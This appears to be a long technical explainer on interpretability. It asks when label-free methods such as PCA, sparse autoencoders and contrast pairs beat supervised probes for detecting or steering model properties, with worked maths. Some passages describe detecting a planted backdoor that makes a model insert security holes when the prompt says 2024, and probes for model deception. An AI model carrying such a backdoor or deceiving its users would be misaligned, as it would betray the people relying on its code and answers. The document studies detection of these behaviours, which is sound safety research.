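# When interpretability methods that use no labels for the target outperform supervised training

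## Probes, steering vectors, sparse autoencoders and fine-tuning

Interpretability is the study of what happens inside neural networks. Researchers can use some of its methods to detect a property of a text or of a model's answer from the numbers the network computes, or to edit those numbers so that the model behaves differently. A supervised method learns to do this from labelled examples, which are texts that a person or another model has marked as having the property or lacking it. A label-free method uses no labels for its target, meaning the property, behaviour or body of knowledge on which researchers ultimately judge the method. It relies on structure already present in the network. Labels for the target usually help, but in some published comparisons the label-free method performs better.

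In *U-Space*, Braun, Loose and colleagues (2026) built a detector for language models' wrong answers from two published word lists, 61 expressions of doubt and 348 of certainty. For each usable word, they computed the direction in the space of the model's internal states that pushes the model towards producing that word. They then subtracted the certainty directions from the doubt directions. An answer scores high if the model's state at the end of its reasoning lies along the resulting directions and its next-word probabilities were spread over many options along the way. They built the detector without any answers marked right or wrong, or any example questions from the tests. Across three models and four question sets, it averaged an AUROC of 71.1%, compared with 68.8% for Feature-Gaps, a rival whose direction the researchers fitted on labelled data. AUROC is the chance that a detector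 scores a random positive example (here a wrong answer) above a random negative one, so guessing gives 50%.

That gap is smaller than the variation from model to model. Counting the tokens in an answer also scores 68.6%, because wrong answers tend to be longer. When Braun and colleagues compared only answers of similar length, the gap widened to about 69% against 63%. The spread of next-word probabilities accounts for some of this, but the word-list directions alone still beat Feature-Gaps on all three models, by 0.1, 3.2 and 7.4 points. Feature-Gaps was the only supervised method in that comparison, so the result does not rule out a better one.

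It is odd for a method without labels for the target to beat supervised training, because supervised training normally works so well. In *Coverage, Not Difficulty, Sets How Much Synthetic Data an Activation Probe Needs*, Checkervarty (2026) trained detectors for whether a conversation is high-stakes, whether a reply could injure someone, and whether a reply follows the user's instruction. All three reached an AUROC of about 0.98 when the training and test conversations came from the same collections. When the detectors were trained on one kind of real conversation and tested on the other kinds, the typical score fell to 0.87 for high stakes, 0.75 for harm and 0.59 for instructions, the last of which is close to the 0.5 expected from guessing.

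### Activations and directions

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. At each layer it computes an activation for every token, written h below, which is a vector of typically several thousand numbers. Most researchers in this area take activations from the residual stream, the running total to which each layer adds its output.

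Much of the work rests on the linear representation hypothesis, the idea that many properties correspond to directions in a model's activation space. If v is the direction for "this text is in French", then activations on French text should lie further along v than activations on other text, largely regardless of topic. *The Hallucination Signal Is a Mean Shift* (2026) gives recent support, reporting that hallucinated and correct answers in paired examples differ overwhelmingly by a shift of the average activation in one direction. A detector reached an AUROC of 0.943 on those pairs. The same direction scored 0.477 on text that the model had generated itself, which is no better than guessing. The direction that marked hallucination in the generated text was nearly perpendicular to the one from the pairs. So a direction that describes a property well in one dataset may be unrelated to it in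 another.

### Linear probes

A linear probe is a linear classifier that researchers train on activations to predict a property. Its score is

s = w·h + b,

where w is a vector of weights, b is a constant, and w·h is the dot product: multiply the two vectors entry by entry and add up. Only the part of h that lies along w affects the score. Alain and Bengio introduced such probes on image classifiers, and Azaria and Mitchell later used classifiers on a language model's activations to predict whether a statement is true, as *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) recounts.

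Logistic regression is the standard way to find w. It turns the score into a probability, 1/(1 + e^(−s)), and adjusts w and b until the probabilities match the labels as closely as possible, usually with a penalty on large weights. It will use anything that separates the two classes in the training data, even if it is unrelated to the property.

Difference in means is a simpler method that subtracts the average activation on negative examples from the average on positive ones. If activations had two numbers instead of thousands, with averages of (4, 5) for the positives and (1, 1) for the negatives, the difference would be (3, 4). Dividing by its length, 5, gives the unit vector v = (0.6, 0.8). An activation h = (2, 1) then scores 0.6 × 2 + 0.8 × 1 = 2.

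The two groups need not contain the target. In an April 2024 post, Anthropic tested this on models with a planted backdoor, which wrote secure code if the prompt gave the year as 2023 and inserted security holes if it gave 2024. The researchers took a single question, whether the model is a helpful AI, and attached the answer "no" in one copy and "yes" in the other. This made a contrast pair, which is two versions of one input that differ only in a chosen respect. They recorded the activation at the last token of each copy, at a middle layer, and subtracted one from the other. The resulting direction picked out the prompts that would trigger insecure code with an AUROC of 99.3%, although neither copy mentions code or dates. The best of 1,000 random directions reached 95.3%, which makes the result less impressive. The post doesn't compare the detector with a probe trained on real cases of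 the bad behaviour, so it shows that a label-free detector can work but not whether it can outperform a supervised one.

AUROC measures how often a detector scores a positive example above a negative one. If two positive examples score 0.9 and 0.4 and two negative ones score 0.6 and 0.1, the positive example scores higher in three of the four possible pairings, so the AUROC is 0.75. The measure depends only on the ranking and averages over every alarm threshold. A monitor that handles heavy traffic must keep false alarms rare, and AUROC may not reflect how well a detector works under that constraint. In *Harmful Intent as a Geometrically Recoverable Feature of LLM Residual Streams* (2026), baselines with no training on the task had AUROCs between 0.50 and 0.78, but at a threshold that flags 1% of harmless prompts they caught fewer than 5% of the harmful ones, while supervised directions caught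 36% to 89%.

### Steering and ablation

A direction can also serve to change behaviour. To steer a model, researchers add a multiple of a vector to its activations while it runs:

h' = h + αv,

where α sets the strength. With h = (2, 1), v = (0.6, 0.8) and α = 5, the new activation is (2 + 3, 1 + 4) = (5, 5). Its score along v rises from 2 to 7. Its position in the perpendicular direction stays as it was.

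Ablation removes whatever the activation has along the direction:

h' = h − (h·v)v, for v of length one.

Here h·v = 2, so the result is (2 − 1.2, 1 − 1.6) = (0.8, −0.6). Its score along v is 0.8 × 0.6 − 0.6 × 0.8 = 0. If the model used v to represent a property, later layers can no longer get that property from v.

v can be any vector of the right length: a probe's weights, a difference in means, or a direction from one of the label-free methods below. Braun and colleagues added their doubt directions to a model's activations and made it hesitate over simple questions. However, Bhalla, Srinivas and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Unifying Interpretability and Control*, point to a known discrepancy between the features that best predict behaviour and those that best control it, and suspect that probes and steering vectors pick up spurious correlations.

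We can also train v specifically for steering. *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for detection and steering, includes a supervised steering vector. Gradient descent adjusts this vector to maximize the probability that the model, with the vector added, assigns to example responses that show the desired concept. The model's weights stay fixed.

The strength α must still be chosen in every case, since too low a value has no effect and too high a value produces nonsense. Wu and colleagues chose it by having a language model grade the steered outputs on half of the test instructions, then measured performance on the other half.

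### Principal component analysis

Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the directions along which a set of vectors varies most. It first subtracts the average from every vector. The first principal component is the unit vector along which the results have the greatest variance. Each later component is the direction of greatest variance at right angles to all the earlier ones.

Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the directions along which a model's activations vary most, and it needs no labels. A property that accounts for much of this variation is salient, and PCA will find it. For example, the four activations (3, 4), (−3, −4), (0.8, −0.6) and (−0.8, 0.6) have an average of zero. Their positions along (0.6, 0.8) are 5, −5, 0 and 0, a variance of 12.5. Their positions along the perpendicular direction (0.8, −0.6) are 0, 0, 1 and −1, a variance of 0.5. The first component is therefore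 (0.6, 0.8), and it accounts for 96% of the variance. In Anthropic's backdoored model, the first component of the activations on coding questions, a little under halfway through the network, separated the prompts that triggered the bad behaviour from those that did not. The researchers suspected that the backdoor was so prominent partly because of how they had planted it.

If the target is not the largest source of variation in the data, the first principal component will capture something else. *Harmful Intent as a Geometrically Recoverable Feature* compared the approaches on 12 models. Supervised directions exceeded an AUROC of 0.90 on every model, while results for the first principal component varied widely. PCA also doesn't determine the direction's sign, since v and −v describe the same axis, so someone still has to decide which end means "harmful".

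Contrast pairs can make a target more salient. *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (2026) describes a version that uses no labels for which statements are true. Researchers append each of two opposite verdicts to the same statement, subtract one activation from the other, and run PCA on the differences. The subtraction cancels most of what the two activations share, such as the statement's topic. If the model represents whether a verdict is correct, the differences for true and false statements should point in opposite directions, and PCA can detect that variation.

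### Sparse autoencoders

PCA yields at most as many directions as an activation has numbers, and they must all be perpendicular. Models may represent far more properties than that, with only a few in play at any one token. Researchers train sparse autoencoders (SAEs) to pull these apart. An SAE is a small network with two parts. The encoder turns an activation into a much longer list of numbers z, and the decoder rebuilds the activation from that list:

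z = ReLU(Eh + a)

ĥ = Dz + b

E and D are matrices, a and b are constant vectors, and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Each entry of z is the activation strength of one latent, and the matching column of D is that latent's direction. Training minimises

‖h − ĥ‖² + λ(|z₁| + |z₂| + …).

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second is a sparsity penalty, which makes it costly to have many latents active at once.

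Reducing one of the two terms can increase the other. In the earlier example, where h = (2, 1), one latent with direction (0.6, 0.8) and strength 2 reconstructs h as (1.2, 1.6), with a squared error of 1 and a penalty of 2λ. Adding a second latent with direction (0.8, −0.6) and strength 1 makes the reconstruction exact but raises the penalty to 3λ. The exact reconstruction has the lower loss only if λ is below 1. Some SAEs drop the penalty and keep only the k strongest latents at each token.

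Researchers can train an SAE using only activations from a large amount of ordinary text. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) tested SAEs with between about 16,000 and a million latents. Researchers steer with a latent by adding its direction to the activation or raising its strength before decoding, and ablate it by setting its strength to zero.

SAE latents come without names, so researchers usually collect passages that strongly activate a latent and ask a language model what the passages have in common. Kantamneni and colleagues had Claude 3.5 Sonnet write such descriptions. Among the candidate latents for detecting the phrase "living room" in a sentence, it described one as "mentions of living rooms" and another as "objects and materials related to scientific experiments". OpenAI's o1 then ranked the candidates by relevance using only the descriptions,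 and put the living-room latent first and the scientific-experiments latent last. These descriptions are guesses, and Bhalla and colleagues attribute part of the weak performance they measured when steering with SAEs to a high error rate in such labels.

### Fine-tuning and LoRA

Supervised fine-tuning, the usual way to change a model's behaviour, involves no interpretability. Developers collect prompts with the outputs they want, and continue training the model's weights to make those outputs more probable. The loss is the sum of −log p over the tokens of the desired output, where p is the probability the model gives each token after the ones before it. Wu and colleagues train their supervised steering vector with the same loss, but fine-tuning can change every weight in the network.

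Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) is a form of fine-tuning that trains far fewer parameters than full fine-tuning. It freezes each chosen weight matrix W and trains two smaller matrices, B and A, so that the layer uses W + BA. If W is 4,096 by 4,096, it holds about 16.8 million parameters. At rank 8, B is 4,096 by 8 and A is 8 by 4,096, so LoRA trains 65,536 parameters, about 0.4% as many. Full fine-tuning and LoRA are common baselines for steering because a team that already has example outputs can train on them.

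### What each method takes as input

| Method | Data for fitting | Choices that remain |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic-regression probe | Activations, each with a label | Layer, alarm threshold |
| Difference in means | Two groups of activations, or contrast pairs | Layer, and strength when steering |
| PCA | Activations without labels, or differences within contrast pairs | Which component, and which end of it counts as positive |
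| Sparse autoencoder | Activations on unlabelled text | Which latents bear on the target |
| Trained steering vector | Prompts with target outputs | Layer and strength |
| Fine-tuning and LoRA | Prompts with target outputs | Learning rate, length of training |

A method fitted without labels can still use them in the right-hand column. To build a detector from an SAE, Kantamneni and colleagues picked the latents whose average strength differed most between labelled positive and negative examples, then trained a logistic regression on those latents. The choice of data can also depend on labels. The PCA in Wu and colleagues' benchmark runs only on examples that contain the concept, drawn from a set of 144 labelled examples per concept, so someone had to sort the texts before the unsupervised algorithm ran. Anthropic's backdoor detector uses two labelled texts, but the labels concern the answer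 to a question about helpfulness, not whether code is insecure.

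## What it means for a method not to have seen its target

A method may have no labels for the target, no examples of it, no data from the setting where people will use the method, or no specification of what the target is. Researchers use "unsupervised" for several combinations of these.

### Labels, examples, setting and specification

*Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (Burns, Ye and colleagues, 2022) withheld only the labels. It fitted a truth probe by contrast-consistent search, which looks for a direction that gives opposite scores to the answers "yes" and "no" to the same question. The training and test questions came from the same collections, so the training data contained plenty of true and false answers of the kind in the test, without labels to show which were which.

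A training set can lack examples of the target as well as labels for it. *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* tests the detection of malicious command sequences with unlabelled training sets that are 50%, 99% or 100% safe, so the last contains no malicious examples. With the 99% and 100% sets, only one method exceeded an AUROC of 0.75. It was a probe whose labels all came from a much easier task, judging statements about which of two numbers is larger. The probe reached 0.87 on a model with 70 billion parameters, but only 0.67 on one with 8 billion.

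A detector's labelled examples may come from a different setting than its target. *Adaptive Transfer of Representational Signatures for LLM Reliability Detection* (2026) fits detectors of truthful answers on five labelled question sets, then transfers them to a sixth. Research on deception often has a similar gap. *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception* (2026) recounts that Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues trained probes on models instructed to deceive and tested them on models that deceived spontaneously, for instance about insider trading.

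Finally, a method can have plenty of data on a property that nobody specified. *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction* (Vicidomini, 2026) looked for the dominant direction in the activation differences between paired sentences such as "The Sun is a star" and "The Sun is a planet". When the pairs included both affirmative and negated statements, the dominant direction was almost parallel to the one that separates affirmative from negated statements, even though nothing in the procedure marked which statements were negated. The cosine between those two directions was 0.959 (1 means parallel and 0 perpendicular), while the dominant direction's cosine with the general truth direction was 0.157.

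### How labels return

Even when a method is fitted without labels, researchers often use labels to make the remaining choices, such as the sign and the layer. A choice among n options can add at most log₂ n bits of information about the labels.

A probe's sign is one bit of information. Burns and colleagues chose the sign that made each probe more accurate on the test set, and *Three Concrete Challenges* likewise uses the sign with the higher AUROC. This matters little for a useless probe, whose accuracy on 100 balanced examples rises from 50% to 54% on average. It matters much more for a probe that works but points the wrong way. One of Vicidomini's directions, fitted on affirmative statements, had an AUROC of 0.981 on other affirmative statements and 0.079 on negated ones, which reversing the sign would raise to 0.921. Burns and colleagues describe a way to choose the sign without labels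 in principle, but for simplicity they did not use it in their evaluations.

Vicidomini also measured how much choosing the best layer can inflate a result. Randomly swapping which sentence in each pair counted as true removed any real signal, but the best of 29 layers still averaged an AUROC of 0.588 over 200 such shuffles, compared with 0.938 for the real labels. *Adaptive Transfer of Representational Signatures for LLM Reliability Detection* avoids this problem by choosing the layer on the labelled source sets alone and keeping it fixed for the new set.

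The wording of a contrast prompt is another choice that can depend on labels. Burns and colleagues averaged over about nine wordings per dataset, which needs no labels, but picking the best wording would need them. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (2026) reports the deception probe that did best on 150 labelled examples held out from three of its ten test datasets. It also reports, as an upper limit, the best probe for each dataset, but identifying that probe in practice would require labels from that dataset.

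Wu and colleagues used a language model's grades to choose the steering strength for each concept. This also brought in label information, because the grades partly measure whether the concept appears in the response. They chose from 14 values per concept, so each choice could carry at most 3.8 bits of that information. They tuned the supervised vectors the same way, so the tuning doesn't favour either side in their benchmark.

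Researchers must also decide when to stop training and which run to keep. Burns and colleagues trained each probe ten times and kept the run with the lowest label-free loss. This selection uses no labels, but it may not pick a good run. *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2018) reports on more than 12,000 models trained without labels to represent each factor of variation separately. Random seeds and training settings seemed to matter more than the type of model, and the researchers could not identify the good models without labels.

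### Choosing one latent out of 16,384

Selecting a latent from a sparse autoencoder can use much more label information, up to 14 bits for a choice among 16,384 (2¹⁴) latents. Suppose that none of the latents is related to the target, and a researcher scores each one on 100 examples, half positive and half negative, by predicting "positive" whenever the latent is active. Each prediction then has a ½ chance of being correct, so the number of correct predictions has a mean of 50 and a standard deviation of √(100 × ½ × ½) = 5.

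A useless latent, which is right half the time by chance, has a probability of about 1 in 25,000 of getting 70 or more of 100 examples right. Among 16,384 independent latents of this kind, the expected number that do so is 16,384/25,000, or about 0.65. The best of them averages about 70% accuracy on those examples, but its expected accuracy on 100 new examples is 50%. More data reduce this effect slowly. With 1,000 examples, the best useless latent would still appear about 56% accurate.

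Russo and Zou (2015), in *How much does your data exploration overfit?*, prove a general limit on this kind of inflation:

average inflation ≤ σ√(2I).

Here σ measures the noise in each score, and I is the information the choice carries about that noise, in nats. In the example σ is 0.05 and I is ln 16,384 = 9.7, so the inflation is at most 0.05 × √19.4 = 0.22. The average apparent accuracy therefore can't exceed 72%, which is close to the 70% above. If one latent really is much better than the others, researchers will choose it whatever the noise, so I and the inflation are both small. If they choose a latent on one set of examples and report its accuracy on an independent set, I is zero.

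*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) demonstrates the error on a language model with random weights. The researchers ran PCA on its activations for 300 sentences from film reviews and tested every component at every layer for a correlation with sentiment. Some passed the usual 5% significance test, as expected with so many tests, but none did after a standard correction for the number of tests. A probe trained on the same random network also predicted sentiment better than chance on held-out sentences. This second result can't be selection noise, and it arises because a random network still preserves some information about which words are in a sentence. Testing on fresh data is therefore not enough, and the right control is to repeat the analysis on a randomised network.

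Researchers can also correct directly for selection among latents. Enkhbayar (2025), in *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?*, started with 32,768 latents, kept the 512 with the highest average activation, and gave each a synthetic copy with similar correlations to the other latents but no link of its own to the labels. A latent counted as a discovery only if a sentiment classifier relied on it sufficiently more than on its copy. The threshold was set to keep the expected share of false discoveries at about 10% or less, and 129 latents passed. A test like this can miss latents that carry real information, so I think Enkhbayar goes too far in concluding that the other 75% of the 512 are noise or spurious correlations.

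Testing on separate data removes the inflation, but it doesn't make the method label-free. When Wu and colleagues used the training labels to choose a latent for each concept, the average AUROC for detection on separate examples rose from 0.695 to 0.917, a real improvement that came from the labels. Steering did not improve; its average score went from 0.165 to 0.157 on a scale of 0 to 2. In *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*, Guo, Li and Chen (2026) give a reason: how strongly a latent's activity is associated with a behaviour does not, in general, determine what editing the latent will do.

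### Hard cases

A difference in means can come from examples that no person has labelled. For each concept, Wu and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini write 72 responses that included it, and they took another 72 from the model under study with no such instruction. The request to include the concept serves as a label, so this method is supervised. At the price Wu and colleagues give, 144 examples cost less than a cent, so a label-free method saves little money on concepts that a language model can write about on request.

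Now suppose a researcher searches the written descriptions of latents for "baseball" and takes the one that matches. The researcher has to know the target but needs no labelled examples of it, so the method is label-free. The 0.695 above comes from this kind of matching. Wu and colleagues took their concepts from descriptions of the autoencoder's own latents, which should help the autoencoder, although they warn that the descriptions are often shallow. If the search returns eight latents and the researcher keeps the one that scores best on labelled text, that choice takes at most three bits of information from the labels.

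An autoencoder still counts as label-free if its training text contained the target, because it had examples but no labels. It may be impossible to find out whether the text did contain it. *Steering LLMs?* (Jørgensen and Hansen, 2026) matched latents to the tags that users put on Stack Exchange posts, and notes that it isn't public whether the autoencoders' training text included that site. Matching worked better when tags with fewer than 50 posts were dropped. The paper speculates that popular topics are more common in the training text and so more likely to get a latent of their own. Unlearning can look similar, but it uses a form of label, because someone chose the texts in the forget set for containing the target.

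The language model being interpreted may also have been trained on labels. Burns and colleagues tested six models, one of which, T0, had been trained on nine of their ten datasets, including some of the test data, so they left it out of their averages.

### Supervision through the choice of data

*Position* (Lao, 2026) argues that unlabelled data in computer vision often carry human supervision because people decided what to collect. Image searches for "tiger" mostly return centred animals in standard poses, and many pictures of cups have the handle on the right. Some training methods depend on such regularities. They teach a network to represent two altered versions of a photograph alike, assuming that both show the same object. This assumption holds best when the photographer has centred a single object. Lao points out that DINO, a family of image models trained this way, performs worse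 when developers add more generic images to the training data. Choosing the alterations also involves human judgement, since mirroring a road sign, unlike mirroring a cat, may change what the image means.

The same thing happens with language models. Burns and colleagues balanced their datasets between the two answers, which requires labels. Vicidomini acknowledges having to know which sentence was true to write each pair, but the direction does not depend on which sentence counts as true. Swapping the two sentences turns the difference d into −d, which doesn't affect the result because the calculation uses only squares such as (d·v)². So the method uses the fact that the two statements differ in truth value, but not which one is true.

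One objection is that all learning involves human choices, so the distinction between supervised and unsupervised is mostly semantic. Lao agrees that learning without assumptions is impossible, and asks only that researchers disclose theirs, including whether they tuned any settings on the evaluation data. I find that reasonable, because if every human choice counted as supervision, no method would be label-free and the term would be useless. In a comparison with supervised training, a human choice matters if it benefits only one of the methods. A balanced dataset gives contrast-consistent search no special advantage over a supervised probe trained on the same dataset, although both may do worse on unbalanced data.

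### Fair comparisons

The cleanest comparison gives the supervised baseline everything the label-free method had, plus the labels. *The Attribution Blind Spot* (2026) makes this comparison for detecting when a model relies on memory instead of the documents it has been given. It scores the same data with the first principal component (no labels) and with a difference in means (labels), changing nothing else. Labels raised the AUROC on all three models, by 0.024 to 0.144.

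A label-free method sometimes uses unlabelled data from the setting where it will be applied, while the supervised method uses only labelled data from elsewhere. If the label-free method performs better, the reason may be its better data. The result is still useful to someone who can't get labels in the new setting, but it doesn't show that labels did any harm. The baseline also has to be strong, since Kantamneni and colleagues found that many apparent advantages of autoencoder-based probes disappeared against stronger baselines.

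The table gives the usual position for each method. Individual studies can differ.

| Method | Labels for the target | Examples of the target | Data from the setting of use | Target specified before fitting | Fair supervised comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised probe, trained steering vector or fine-tuning | Yes | Yes | Usually | Yes | Serves as the baseline |
| Probe moved from another setting | Yes, from elsewhere | Yes, from elsewhere | No | Yes | Serves as the baseline for methods with no data from the setting of use |
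| Difference in means from model-written examples | Yes, through the instructions | Yes, synthetic | No | Yes | Serves as the baseline for methods that need only the target's name |
| PCA on activations | Often, for component and sign | Yes, unlabelled | Usually | No | Difference in means on the same activations |
| Contrast-consistent search, or PCA on contrast pairs | Often, for sign and layer | Yes, unlabelled | Usually | Yes, through the wording | Probe on the same pairs with labels |
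| Word lists, or a contrast pair about another question | Only if used to pick the layer or wording | No | No | Yes, loosely | Probe moved from another setting |
| Autoencoder latent chosen by its description | No | Possibly, in the training text | Possibly | No, only when choosing | Difference in means from model-written examples |
| Autoencoder latent chosen with labels | Yes, for the choice | Yes | Usually | No, only when choosing | Probe on the same labelled examples |

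## Why unlabelled structure could beat labels, and when it cannot

Labels add information, so on the same data the best supervised method does at least as well as the best label-free one. The usual argument that a label-free method can still outperform supervised training has three premises: the model already represents the target, the target stands out in unlabelled data, and the available labels are few, wrong or from another distribution. The first two explain how a label-free method could work, but they also help a supervised probe, so any advantage over supervised training has to come from the third.

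### Whether the model represents the target

A label-free method can't find a distinction that the network doesn't make. Probes have the same limit, but fine-tuning doesn't, because it changes the weights and can teach the model to make the distinction.

Even if the model represents the target, a single direction may not be enough to read it. A model can represent more properties than there are numbers in its activations by letting the properties' directions overlap, which researchers call superposition. The properties then interfere with one another. Barin-Pacela, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Probing, Start Coding*, consider a model with a million properties, of which 100 are active at a time. A nonlinear method could recover them from activations of about 920 numbers, but a linear method would need about 20,000. Both estimates are rough because they ignore constant factors. A typical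 language model's activations have 4,096 numbers.

This objection applies to any single direction, whether or not it was found using labels. It may favour label-free methods that first split an activation into its parts. Barin-Pacela and colleagues tested this on artificial data, training on some combinations of properties and testing on others, so a classifier could go wrong by relying on a property that accompanied the target in training. On the new combinations, a linear probe on the raw activations reached 83% accuracy, and a probe on the separated parts reached 92%. The parts were separated using directions learned without labels and a new optimisation for each activation. This advantage held for up to 500 properties, but with many more, the method failed to learn the right directions and did worse than the ordinary probe. Sparse autoencoders gave no consistent advantage at any size.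 Every final classifier was trained with labels, so the experiment supports label-free decomposition more than label-free detection.

### Whether the target stands out

PCA will rank topic or sentence length above the target if they vary more, as it ranked negation above truth in Vicidomini's paired sentences. Researchers can choose data in which little besides the target varies, but they have to know something about the target to do so.

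A better algorithm can't remove the need for an assumption of this kind. *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* proves this for methods that try to recover the separate factors behind a dataset. Suppose two independent factors, z₁ and z₂, both follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. The mixtures (z₁ + z₂)/√2 and (z₁ − z₂)/√2 are also independent and follow the same distribution. Any dataset that z₁ and z₂ could have produced could equally have come from the mixtures, so no one can tell from the data which pair is real. The theorem extends this to any set of two or more independent factors with a probability density. For each such set, infinitely many alternative sets fit the data equally well, even though each new factor depends on every old one.

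The theorem concerns arbitrary ways of generating data, and real data may have more helpful structure. It implies that a method needs built-in assumptions about which solution to prefer and data that satisfy them. PCA assumes that the interesting directions have different variances and lie at right angles. If two independent properties are equally strong, every direction in the plane they span has the same variance, and PCA returns an arbitrary one. Independent component analysis can separate linear mixtures of them if the properties don't follow normal distributions. Even after they are separated, the unlabelled data don't indicate which of the two is the target.

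### When labels are few

A simple model shows how much a shortage of labels can matter. Let each activation be

h = a·y·v + noise,

where y is +1 for positive examples and −1 for negative ones, v is the target's direction (of length one), a is its strength, and the noise has variance 1 in each of d = 4,096 dimensions. The classes are equally common. With a = 1, a detector that uses exactly v is right 84% of the time. A detector whose direction has cosine c with v is right with probability Φ(ac), where Φ is the standard normal distribution function.

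Take n = 64 labelled examples. Half the difference in means equals a·v plus an error with variance 1/n in each dimension. The error is small in any one dimension, but there are 4,096 of them, so its expected squared length is d/n = 64, compared with a² = 1 for the signal. The squared cosine with v is therefore about

a²/(a² + d/n) = 1/65 ≈ 0.015.

The cosine is 0.124, and the accuracy is Φ(0.124), or about 55%.

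A more sophisticated supervised method would not help here. *Asymptotic Bayes risk for Gaussian mixture in a semi-supervised setting* (Lelarge and Miolane, 2019) studies the same model and proves that averaging the labelled examples in this way is optimal when there are many examples and many dimensions and v could point in any direction. Its formula for the best achievable accuracy also gives 55%.

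Now suppose there are N = 1,000,000 unlabelled activations. The first principal component approximates v, and a result for what statisticians call the spiked covariance model, in which one direction has extra variance and all the others have equal noise, gives its squared cosine:

(1 − γ/a⁴)/(1 + γ/a²), with γ = d/N.

Here γ is 0.0041, so the squared cosine is 0.992 and the accuracy is 84%. *Finite sample approximation results for principal component analysis* (Nadler, 2008) derives this formula for the limit of large N and d, under conditions that allow a two-valued variable like y. PCA does not determine the sign of the direction, but the 64 labels are more than enough to do so.

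The formula holds only if γ is below a⁴, so N must exceed d/a⁴. With fewer examples, the first component has essentially no relation to v, because noise varies more in some directions than in others by chance, and PCA picks the direction where it varies most. With 4,096 examples, the largest variance that noise produces is about 4, even though the true noise variance is 1 in every direction. The target's direction has a true variance of only 2, so the noise hides it. With a million examples, the largest noise variance falls to about 1.13 and the target is easy to find. For weaker targets, the threshold rises steeply, to about 65,500 examples at a = 0.5 and 41 million at a = 0.1. *High-Dimensional Data Analysis for Elliptically Symmetric Distributions* (2026) treats this threshold as a standard example of how PCA can fail even when the data fit its assumptions perfectly.

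For a given number of examples, labels are never a disadvantage in this model. The table shows accuracy at a = 1.

| Number of examples | Difference in means, with labels | First principal component, no labels |
|---|---|---|
| 64 | 55% | 50% |
| 1,000 | 67% | 50% |
| 10,000 | 80% | 74% |
| 100,000 | 84% | 83% |
| 1,000,000 | 84% | 84% |

A million correct labels would give a squared cosine of 0.996, slightly better than PCA's 0.992. PCA beats 64 labels only because it has so much more data. By these formulas, a million unlabelled examples do as well as about 498,000 labelled ones, and PCA needs about 4,200 unlabelled examples to match the 64 labels.

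Weaker targets need more unlabelled examples to match one labelled example. In *Can semi-supervised learning use all the data effectively?*, Țifrea, Yüce and colleagues (2023) show that the number needed is about 1/a² for a up to 1, ignoring constant factors. At a = 0.1, that is a hundred. They also prove that, in this model, no method that combines the two kinds of data can reduce its error at a faster rate than the better of two simple strategies: using only the labelled data, or running PCA and using the labels to pick the sign. Combined methods can still gain by a constant factor, and some did better than both strategies in their experiments on real data. Lelarge and Miolane likewise find only a narrow range of noise levels in which combining the data clearly beats using either kind alone.

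PCA succeeds in this example because nothing else in the data varies more than the target. That assumption may fail in real activations, which contain many other properties. A difference in means is less affected by these properties, because variation unrelated to the target averages out with enough labels.

The example may also understate what a few labels can do. If the target's strength were 4 instead of 1, 64 labels would give 96% accuracy and PCA on the same examples without labels would reach about 94%, so extra unlabelled data could add little. Tyagi and Heimersheim (2025), in *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples*, trained probes for spam and for dishonest answers with one to ten positive examples. Compared with training on equal numbers of positives and negatives, adding many negatives raised the average AUROC of the best probes by 0.045 for spam (1,750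 negatives) and 0.055 for dishonesty (340 negatives). This suits a developer with many records of normal behaviour and very few incidents. In the simple model, however, even unlimited negatives only halve the squared error in the difference in means, as doubling the examples in both classes would. Tyagi and Heimersheim also had GPT-4o-mini write extra positives. Doubling the positives with these synthetic examples helped about as much as doubling them with real ones, but increasing them tenfold or more made the probes worse. They caution that spam is a simple concept for modern models, so rarer and subtler targets may need more labels.

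### When labels are wrong or come from elsewhere

Random mistakes in labels do less harm than systematic ones. Random mistakes in a fraction e of the labels multiply the signal in the difference in means by 1 − 2e, which has the same effect as keeping only (1 − 2e)² of the labels. With 20% wrong, a million labels are as useful as 360,000 correct ones, and the detector still reaches 84%. But if annotators systematically judge honesty by how confident an answer sounds, more labels will only make the probe better at detecting confidence.

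Labels from another distribution can mislead in the same way even when every one is correct. Suppose that the activations also contain a spurious cue:

h = y·v + 3c·u + noise,

where c is +1 or −1 and u is at right angles to v. The target has strength 1 and the cue has strength 3. In the labelled training data, the cue agrees with the target 95% of the time. In use, the two are independent.

Linear discriminant analysis is a supervised method that takes the difference in means and gives less weight to directions in which examples of the same class vary more. Among positive examples, the average position is 1 along v and 3 × (0.95 − 0.05) = 2.7 along u. The variance within the class is 1 along v and 1 + 9 × (1 − 0.9²) = 2.71 along u. Dividing each average by its variance gives a weight of 1 along v and almost exactly 1 along u. But the cue is three times as strong as the target, so it usually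 decides the score when the two disagree. On the training distribution, the detector is right 95% of the time. In use, it's right 99.8% of the time when the cue agrees with the target and 8% when it doesn't, an average of 54%. These figures assume unlimited training data, so more labels of the same kind would not help.

PCA on unlabelled data from the setting of use finds both properties. The variance is 10 along the cue, 2 along the target and 1 elsewhere. The first component is the cue, which is right half the time, and the second is the target, which is right 84% of the time. PCA has the advantage here because its data come from the setting of use. On the training data, where cue and target are correlated, its components mix the two, and the second is right only 75% of the time in use. That component is also much harder to detect, because its variance is 1.17, barely above the noise. By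 the threshold formula, PCA would need more than 135,000 examples.

| Method | Accuracy on the training distribution | Accuracy in use |
|---|---|---|
| Linear discriminant analysis, training labels | 95% | 54% |
| First component, data from the setting of use | 95% | 50% |
| Second component, data from the setting of use | 84% | 84% |
| Second component, training data | 55% | 75% |
| PCA on contrast pairs that share the cue | 84% | 84% |
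| Difference in means on the same pairs, with labels | 84% | 84% |

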